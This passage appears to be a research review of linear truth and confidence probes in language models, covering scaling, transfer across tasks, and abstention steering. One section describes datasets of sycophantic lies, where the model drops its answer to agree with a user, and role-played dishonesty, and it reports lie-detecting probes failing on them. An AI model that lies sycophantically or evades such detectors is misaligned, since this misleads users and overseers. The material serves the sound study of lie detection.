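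Wu and Wei's main experiment covers 20 base models from five families. They built about a million statements from Wikidata5M, a database of facts. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The test statements use relations that never appear in training, so a probe might be trained on birthplaces and tested on marriages. One of their probes is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer. They choose that layer separately for each model from several relative depths.

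In every family, the error falls roughly as a power of model size:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls as N grows. Doubling N multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−α).

| Family | Base models | α | Error after doubling the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.47 | × 0.72 |
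| Gemma-4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.46 | × 0.73 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.29 | × 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.28 | × 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 (Mistral AI) | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.06 | × 0.96 |

The Llama finding that truth probes do better in larger models holds in all five families, but the size of the improvement varies. At the fitted rates, a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the error by about two thirds in Qwen3.5 but by only 12% in Ministral-3. The Ministral-3 figure comes from three models over a narrow range of sizes, but that range probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Wu and Wei fitted the same formula to every set of three neighbouring sizes in Qwen2.5, α never fell below 0.19. A second kind of probe, which reads every layer and token, also improved least with size in Ministral-3.

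A method that does not use a linear probe was also more accurate in larger models. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) scores answers using vectors inside the feed-forward blocks. Its accuracy was 70.3% in Gemma-2-2B and 78.4% in Gemma-2-9B, and 66.0% and 70.2% in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2.

Some of the fall in error with model size must come from larger models knowing more facts, so it doesn't by itself show that they have a clearer truth direction. Many of Wu and Wei's facts are deliberately obscure, and no probe can read a statement's truth from a model that doesn't know the answer. Vicidomini's results show how much this can matter within one model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction scored an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs about well-known facts, but 0.792 on pairs from a dataset where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of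 facts correctly. Logistic regression on the full activations also dropped, from 0.989 to 0.854. Separating knowledge from the clarity of the truth direction would require scoring each model only on facts it can recall.

Wu and Wei's truth statements are also all affirmative, so their results can't show whether probes improve with size because t_G grows, t_P grows, or both. The results therefore don't show whether larger Qwen or Gemma models handle negation better. The evidence that size affects how models handle negation still comes from Llama.

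### Mixture-of-experts models and models above 100 billion parameters

Many recent open-weight models use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the parameters active for any one token are far fewer than the total. Wu and Wei tested five of these models with the single-layer probe, and two belong to families in the table above. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters, 3 billion active) had an error of 0.044. The trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 at its total size and 0.089 at its active size. Gemma-4 26B-A4B had an error of 0.071, between the predictions of 0.056 at its total size and 0.131 at its active size.

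According to the fitted trends, the two models match ordinary models of about 13 and 15 billion parameters. The other three, Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B and two Nemotron models from Nvidia, had errors between 0.058 and 0.092, but there are no ordinary models from their families to compare them with. Truth probes clearly work in mixture-of-experts models, at least on affirmative statements.

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, well below the largest open-weight models. Truth-probe studies of open-weight models above 100 billion parameters are hard to find and may not exist. Extending the Qwen2.5 trend that far would be a guess, especially because the rate of improvement differs much between families.

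## Truth probes across tasks, layers and prompt formats

The truth probes described so far mostly classified short factual statements that the model read on their own. Researchers disagree about how well truth directions carry over to other material. Bürger and colleagues argued that one general direction separates true from false across topics. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that each task has its own truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both kinds, along with directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others. All three groups tested at least two model families, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from differences in the families they studied. The groups did use different tasks, prompts and measures of similarity.

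### Facts, counting and arithmetic

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi showed that a probe's behaviour under negation depends on the layer. They also varied the difficulty of the task, using nine sets of statements. Three sets require only recall: statements about where a city is, their negations, and pairs of city statements joined by "and". Three involve counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", with harder versions that list five or six cities. Three are equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", where the false answers are off by at most 10. They trained a logistic probe on the last token at every layer of two Llama models (3B and 8B) and two Gemma-2 models (2B and 9B).

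In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for recall were nearly perfect from early or middle layers. The probes for arithmetic and for longer lists of cities became accurate much later, presumably because the model has to compute a sum or a count before it can check one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used in LLaMA3-8B, the probe for one-operation equations reached an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25 it was strong, and it also averaged 0.96 on the three recall tasks. An analysis of layer 12 alone would have missed this direction, which works for both arithmetic and recall.

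Counting was harder than recall at any depth. Probes for two-city lists were nearly perfect, but a model can judge those by checking each city separately. With three cities the AUROC dropped to about 0.8, and it fell little further with four or five, which suggests the difficulty comes from counting rather than list length.

A probe may transfer poorly to a new task because the model encodes truth along a different direction there, or because it hardly encodes truth at all. The direction seems to differ for five-city counting, where a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 and a probe trained on the task itself scored 0.82. Weak encoding looks more likely for three-operation equations. Probes trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on them, but under one prompt even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether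 the models could solve these problems when asked, so some of the failures may come from problems the models cannot solve. Length may also contribute, because the harder statements are longer.

In all four models, regardless of size or family, probes transferred well among the recall tasks and poorly to the harder counting tasks. It is less certain that probe accuracy on arithmetic rises only in later layers across models, because Poulis and colleagues plot accuracy by layer for every model but describe the delay only for Llama-3.1-8B.

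A low transfer score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's LLaMA-2 results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. When trained on "larger than" comparisons and tested on "smaller than" ones, this classifier got every answer wrong, as would a probe that tracked only whether the first number is bigger. The published probes were 7% accurate in the 13B model and 55% accurate in the 70B model. The 13B probe therefore did hardly better than the wording classifier, while the 70B probe did far better, even though its accuracy was close to chance.

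### Instructions and the position of a lie

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles for the recall tasks. Directions from differently worded instructions were close to one another.

Control prompts, tested only on Llama-3.1-8B, help to locate the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" moved the direction somewhat, but transfer between tasks was about the same as for bare statements. The full effect therefore seems to need both a question about correctness and a cue to answer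 it. One explanation is that the last token of such a prompt encodes the answer the model is about to give, and the probe detects that answer.

Instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to recall tasks when the statements were bare, but averaged 0.96 across the instructed prompts. In the Llama models, the improvement was in transfer from arithmetic to recall, while in the Gemma-2 models it was more pronounced in transfer from counting to recall. A researcher therefore could not predict from one family which tasks would benefit in the other.

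Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested truth probes on conversations, which any practical lie detector would have to handle. They took 5,202 statements from Bürger's datasets and presented them as the words of an assistant. Three short formats ended with the true or false statement, and longer versions continued with small talk. They trained linear probes on the last token in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, using layers 12 to 20, and always tested them on a topic left out of training.

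In both models, probes trained on bare statements worked well on the short conversations and poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not help, and Bürger's TTPD classifier had the same problem. The researchers suspected that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the earlier lie, so they ended every conversation by asking the model, in a fixed phrase, whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations then improved greatly in both models, though transfer between some of the short formats became slightly less accurate. Ending with a request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the improvement must therefore come from giving all the prompts the same ending, and the rest from asking about truth.

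This failure may be due more to where the probe was applied than to the truth direction itself. The information could still be present at the token where the lie ended, but Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did not probe that token in the longer conversations. Their accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because they subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which someone monitoring a single live conversation would not have.

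Most comparisons between datasets change style, subject and source at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested these changes separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet language. The prompt always asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained probes on the textbook style in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

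| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialty | about 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.095 (0.064 to 0.126, depending on the model) |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

The writing-style figures use the best layer for each style, chosen on the test data, while the figures for new collections keep the layer chosen on the original questions. This difference makes the probes look a little more robust to changes in style than to changes in source, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap with MedMCQA. Rewriting MedMCQA questions to look like the training questions did not explain the fall either, so something else about the collection must matter, perhaps how its wrong answers were chosen.

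### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian and colleagues make the strongest claim against a general direction. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini (a Microsoft model) questions from seven datasets: four of general questions, one of biology and two of mathematics. A language model graded the answers, and logistic probes predicted the grade from activations at the end of each answer. The probes therefore predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is different from whether a statement someone else wrote is true.

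In Qwen's last layer, probes transferred among three of the general datasets but did poorly when transferred to or from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair that transferred best was above 0.7. Across pairs, cosine similarity and transfer correlated at 0.59. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of these probes, fewer than 15% of the dimensions with nonzero weights overlapped. Llama and Phi gave similar results, with even lower cosine similarities.

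A cosine below 0.5 is not good evidence that two directions are unrelated. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore a substantial overlap, although the right baseline for trained probes is probably higher than 0.02 because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

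Another of their results counts partly against their conclusion. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the seven probes' weights. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign of orthogonality, because overlapping directions would have interfered. But it also means that one direction can classify answers in all seven datasets. If seven directions of equal length are at right angles to one another, their sum has a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them. A direction can therefore work nearly as well as a task's own probe even when their cosine is low enough that Azizian and colleagues would call them nearly orthogonal.

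Their results on unseen tasks are harder to reconcile with a general truth direction. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. Even the best weighted combination of the other six directions, chosen using labels from the seventh dataset, did not close the gap. Neither did a more complex classifier made of 16 small neural networks.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found low cosines between tasks for supplied answers too. They calculated each task's direction as the mean difference between right and wrong answers, using 50 questions per task, in two Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were science questions (ARC), high-school biology (MMLU) and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, no cosine between tasks exceeded 0.10.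 Gemma-2-2B had cosines of 0.25 between science and biology and 0.30 between science and TruthfulQA. The directions were further apart in the larger Llama than in the smaller one, but closer together in the larger Qwen2.5 than in the smaller one.

The biology result shows that a low cosine can be misleading. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were nearly orthogonal, yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20.4 points more accurate than choosing them by the model's own probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement. It was estimated from a small set of examples that Armstrong and colleagues describe as noisy, and a badly estimated direction will have a low cosine with almost any other direction.

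The TruthfulQA result is more convincing because that direction worked on its own task, raising accuracy by 38 to 45 points in the three smallest models, compared with 5 to 13 for the science direction. But Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, so it may partly track cautious wording instead of truth.

### A cosine that accounts for variation in the activations

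Ying and colleagues replace the ordinary cosine with one weighted by how the activations vary. For two probes w_A and w_B, the Mahalanobis cosine is:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which describes how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine. Dimensions that barely vary contribute little, because they hardly affect any probe's scores.

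For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 9 and 0.01, and take the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The probes differ only in their weights on the second dimension, where the texts hardly vary, so they rank the texts almost identically.

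In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 200, so the ordinary cosine mostly reflects dimensions in which the activations barely vary.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of those scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If one probe separates the test data well and the other gives almost the same scores, the second must separate it well too. The measure shows which probes are equivalent in practice, but it doesn't explain why a model would use different directions. It also can't be used to predict a failure before anyone has labelled data from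 the new domain, since w_B is trained on that domain.

### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer on five types of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They had about 4,000 ethical examples and 1,200 of each of the other types. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, and their probes read the average activation over the assistant's reply at layer 33.

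Ying and colleagues added two datasets designed to make such probes fail. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked the questions again as a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest cases, the user proposed the answer the model had already given. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against what the user expected, so they labelled it a lie.

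Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five types also transferred well to the others, reaching 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements, but they fell to about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

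That general direction works on both kinds of data, so it must track something other than literal truth, such as whether a statement fits what the context calls for. In the expectation-inverted data, the statements labelled honest are the false ones, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 there. The AUROC of 0.28 fits this reading, since a probe that partly tracked literal truth would have learned it with the sign reversed. Transfer among the five types is better evidence for a shared truth direction than the joint probe is.

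Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of transfer. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves the models' representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. Probes trained on the non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70B and 8B base models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, the probe directions moved apart after post-training only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, so the evidence for this effect is weaker in Qwen than in Llama.

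They did not test Gemma, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie probes also fail under role-play in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, often more severely than in Llama.

Ying and colleagues also looked for broad and narrow truth directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until they had five orthogonal directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain. After they removed the directions shared by all or several domains, probes trained on a single domain could still classify that domain, but most were close to chance on the others. This is direct evidence that narrow truth directions exist alongside broader ones.

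One experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 5%. No one has run this steering test on another model.

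### One direction, many, or a range

A probe trained on many tasks and tested on those same tasks cannot settle the dispute. Suppose each of ten tasks has its own truth direction, and texts from one task do not vary along the directions of the others. The sum of the ten directions would then classify every task perfectly, even though the model has no general truth direction. Ying's and Azizian's joint probes could both be such sums.

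A better test would train a probe on increasing numbers of tasks while leaving one task out entirely. If there is one general direction, the gap between this probe and one trained on the left-out task should shrink towards zero. If each task has its own direction, the gap should remain however many tasks are added. If directions range from general to specific, the gap should close for some left-out tasks and remain for others, and narrow probes should still work after the shared directions are removed.

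Azizian's version of this test, with six training tasks, left a large gap in three families. Six tasks may be too few, since Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu et al., 2024) as finding robust transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. The studies also need to use the same labels to be comparable. A probe for whether a model's own answers are correct could be detecting question difficulty, which need not be represented the same way in biology and arithmetic. Simple factual statements written by someone else do seem to share a truth direction within each model tested.

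The idea that models have a range of truth directions fits the present results best, though partly because it rules out so little. It would be easier to test if it also predicted which directions will be close together, and Vicidomini offers some evidence that such predictions are possible. He fitted a separate truth direction for each category of fact in 14 small models from six families, then compared the arrangement of these directions between models. The arrangements were similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for noise in each model's measurements. The relations between narrow truth directions may therefore replicate across families better than any single direction does. The categories all involve recalled facts, and he leaves open whether the arrangement extends to truths that a model has to compute.

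| Limit | Study | Models | Same failure in each family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor transfer from recall to harder counting | Poulis and colleagues | Llama (2), Gemma (2) | Yes |
| Instructions change transfer between tasks | Poulis and colleagues | Llama (2), Gemma (2) | Yes, but for different pairs of tasks |
| Truth in arithmetic is readable only in later layers | Poulis and colleagues | Described for Llama-3.1-8B | **One model only** |
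| Poor transfer between question-answering tasks | Azizian and colleagues | Qwen, Llama, Phi (1 each) | Yes |
| Low cosines between answer directions | Armstrong and colleagues | Llama (2), Qwen (2), Gemma (1) | Mostly; partial alignment in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Failure on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | One family |
| Post-training separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods | Ying and colleagues | Llama (3), Qwen (2) | Yes in Llama; in Qwen, depends on the probe's settings |
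| The general direction steers worse than narrow ones | Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | **One model only** |
| Failure when the lie comes earlier in a conversation | Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Llama, Ministral (1 each) | Yes |
| Loss of accuracy with a new writing style | Mishra and colleagues | Gemma (2), Qwen (1), Llama (1) | Yes |

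## Probes for confidence and answer correctness

Azizian and colleagues trained probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Researchers often call such a prediction the model's confidence, but they also use the word for the spread of the model's output distribution and for a number that the model outputs as its confidence. These three measurements can give conflicting results for the same answer.

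### Three measurements called confidence

A confidence probe turns activations into an estimated probability that the model's answer is, or will be, correct. Researchers can read the activations either at the end of the question or after the answer. In both cases, the probe needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

Measuring the output distribution requires no training. A common measure is the entropy of the first answer token:

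H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.33. If it splits the probability evenly between four tokens, H is 1.39. Researchers also use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, or sample several answers and count how many agree.

Stated confidence is the answer a model writes, such as "80%" or "almost certain", when a prompt asks how sure it is. Researchers can collect it even when a company gives them access only to the model's text.

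Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may answer "Sydney" in every sample, so the entropy of its answers is low, and state that it is 95% sure. A probe could still give a low score if the activations contain some sign of the error, but it might just as well give a high one. A model undecided between "Holland" and "the Netherlands" has high entropy even if either answer would count as correct.

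### Labels that change with the model

A confidence probe's labels come from each model's own answers, whereas a truth probe's labels stay the same across models because a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true regardless of the model. Refitting a confidence probe in a new family therefore changes the labels as well as the activations. If the AUROC drops, the new model may represent its own correctness less clearly, or its errors may be harder to predict.

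Sadeghi and Becker measured how much these labels differ. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B the same 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and creative works of varying popularity, and collected six answers to each. They compared which questions each model answered correctly at least once. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.56 and 0.65 for pairs of models. If two models can each answer a fifth of the questions and κ is 0.6, each model cannot answer about a third of the questions that the other can.

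The models overlapped even less in the wrong answers they consistently repeated. Depending on the pair, 9% to 63% of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors in the other. The low end is partly due to unequal error counts, since Gemma made 576 consistent errors and Qwen only 83.

Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the answer options of a science test as right or wrong, so the labels were the same for every model. In all five models, choosing options with their mean difference direction was more accurate than choosing by the model's own log-probabilities. The improvement was 9.7 points in Llama 1B and 13.4 in Llama 8B, 20.1 in Qwen 1.5B and 32.0 in Qwen 7B, and 22.1 in Gemma-2-2B. The larger improvement in Qwen than in Llama therefore can't come from a different mix of right and wrong answers. However, picking the right option is a different task from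 predicting whether the model's own answer will be right.

Their results also depended heavily on the choice of comparison. When they subtracted activations for an empty answer instead of wrong answers, the resulting direction did worse than log-probabilities in all three smaller models. They concluded that it mostly tracked whether an answer was present.

### Predicting success from the question alone

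In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations can predict, before it produces any text, that it will answer correctly. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, counting a DeepSeek model built on Qwen as a Qwen model. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They recorded activations at the last token of each question and computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They then tested this direction on other datasets, including GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems.

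The table gives AUROCs for the direction learned from trivia, with the model's stated confidence on trivia for comparison.

| Model | Trivia | Countries of cities | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K | Stated confidence, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.534 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.601 | 0.643 |
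| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.552 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.579 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.578 | 0.515 |

In every model, the direction transferred to simple arithmetic but hardly at all to GSM8K, so the difficulty seems to lie in multi-step problems rather than in numbers. Training on more trivia questions did not help. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on held-out GSM8K questions, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems, though this may just be how long or complicated the problem is.

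The trivia result could also partly reflect question difficulty. As a baseline, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model's internal state. On trivia, the better of these classifiers beat the probe in all six models except Llama 3.3 70B. A good probe score on held-out trivia is therefore poor evidence that a model represents its own abilities.

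The results on new datasets are more persuasive. The probe beat the text classifier in all six models on cities and on the birth years of notable people, and in five of the six on Olympic medals. The activations evidently contain information that transfers between factual topics and that a classifier cannot easily learn from the wording.

The probe usually outperformed stated confidence too, but there were exceptions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, stated confidence predicted correctness in mathematics better than the probe, which was trained on trivia. Stated confidence scored 0.913 on simple arithmetic and 0.598 on GSM8K, compared with 0.835 and 0.499 for the probe.

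Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer. The probe tended to score these questions lower than the ones the model attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction tracks confidence. One would expect the same pattern if the direction tracked whether the model had encountered the subject before.

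### Stated confidence and probes before and after answering

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared stated and probed confidence both before the model answered a question and afterward. He used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and three Qwen3 models, with nine datasets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. He trained logistic probes at every eighth layer on activations from the prompts that asked for a confidence rating.

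These are the AUROCs after answering, with all probes read at layer 16:

| Model | Facts, stated | Facts, probe | Mathematics, stated | Mathematics, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The probe ranks answers better than stated confidence does in all ten comparisons, and also on logic. Its advantage on mathematics is small in every model. Layer 16 isn't at the same relative depth in each model, so the exact differences between families mean little.

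Kale also measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is how far confidence differs from accuracy. Kale sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. A model can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

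On factual recall and logic, the best probes had an ECE 0.17 to 0.20 lower than that of the models' stated confidence. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on about a thousand labelled answers. That training corrects a general tendency towards overconfidence, and the stated confidence was not corrected in the same way. AUROC is fairer because it depends only on the ranking. But Kale's conclusion that activations contain more information about confidence than models express would be easier to accept if he had included a text-only classifier like the one in *No Answer Needed*.

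Stated confidence was generally more informative after the model had answered. Its AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in all five open-weight models and all three domains. The closed models were less consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic.

Kale then tried to get some of this improvement before the model answered. He trained a probe on activations after the answer and used its estimated probabilities as targets for a second predictor, whose only input was the activations before the answer. This predictor beat an ordinary question-only probe, with average AUROCs of 0.731 against 0.696 on facts, 0.696 against 0.628 on logic and 0.652 against 0.634 on mathematics. With 500 training examples, it also lowered ECE in every model, for instance from 0.231 to 0.192 in Llama and from 0.246 to 0.175 in Mistral.

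Less noisy training labels could explain this more simply than the model anticipating its later confidence. Whether a single answer is right is partly luck, so labels of 0 and 1 are noisy. Replacing them with probabilities from a better probe removes some of the noise and makes the predictor easier to train. In the experiments with only 25 training examples, the first probe had also learned from a full training set, so the second predictor benefited from many more labels than the probe it beat.

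The improvement carried over to new datasets in the same domain, at least with enough training data, but Kale found no consistent improvement when training in one domain and testing in another. The cross-domain result is consistent with the failure on GSM8K, and both results cover Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

### How a model produces a stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations of stated confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model may work out its confidence when asked, or it may have already assessed the answer and retrieve the result. The prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence.

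The line break is useful because it comes before the request. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so anything the model encodes about confidence there cannot depend on the request. The researchers calculated a direction that distinguishes high from low confidence and added it at different tokens. This changed the stated rating most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

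A direction might change a model's confidence by changing how the model represents the answer's content. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from one question into another. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations must have carried something specific to confidence.

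They also tested the effect of blocking attention between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the last token to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking direct attention from the last token to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. This supports the view that the model retrieves an earlier assessment instead of calculating a new one. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could still reach the last token through the many tokens in between.

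The stored information includes more than the answer's probability. A linear probe on the line-break activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness no better than the answer's average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). The variance that log-probabilities leave unexplained could reflect an evaluation of this kind, familiarity with the topic, or how the model tends to use the rating scale.

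Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break plays the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in most of their tests on Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model from Mistral AI. In Magistral, replacing the line-break activations with an average did not disrupt the rating. They attribute this to the written reasoning, which holds further copies of the information. Confidence seems to first become available at the same place in three families, but the models seem to differ in how much they depend on that place.

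### Steering towards "unknown" on PopQA

A confidence direction could help make a model abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on their PopQA questions. For each question, the model gave its default answer and five sampled answers, and the prompt allowed "I don't know". They took the errors where none of the six answers was correct and classified them by how often the samples repeated the wrong default answer. They called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did.

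They built an "unknown" direction from the mean difference between questions with no correct answer and questions with at least one. They added it from the last token of the prompt onward, at a strength that disturbed unrelated text only slightly. The first four rows of the table show the percentage-point change in the share of abstentions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
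| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Probe gate: benefit kept, cost paid | 65%, 33% | 84%, 29% | 95%, 80% |
| Entropy gate: benefit kept, cost paid | 90%, 46% | 76%, 43% | 98%, 80% |

In all three families, steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but left nearly all confident errors in place. Part of the reason is that uncertain answers are easier to change. Stronger pushes in random directions also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones. In Llama, the strongest push along the "unknown" direction raised abstention on confident errors by 40 points, but it also made the model abstain on 33% more of the questions it had answered correctly.

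The name "unknown" may overstate what the direction represents. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions with no correct answer. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model abstains on from those it answers correctly, so it is unsurprising that adding it produces abstentions. Adding it also did not help the models find correct answers they could sometimes give. When the default answer was wrong but a sample was right, adding the direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction.

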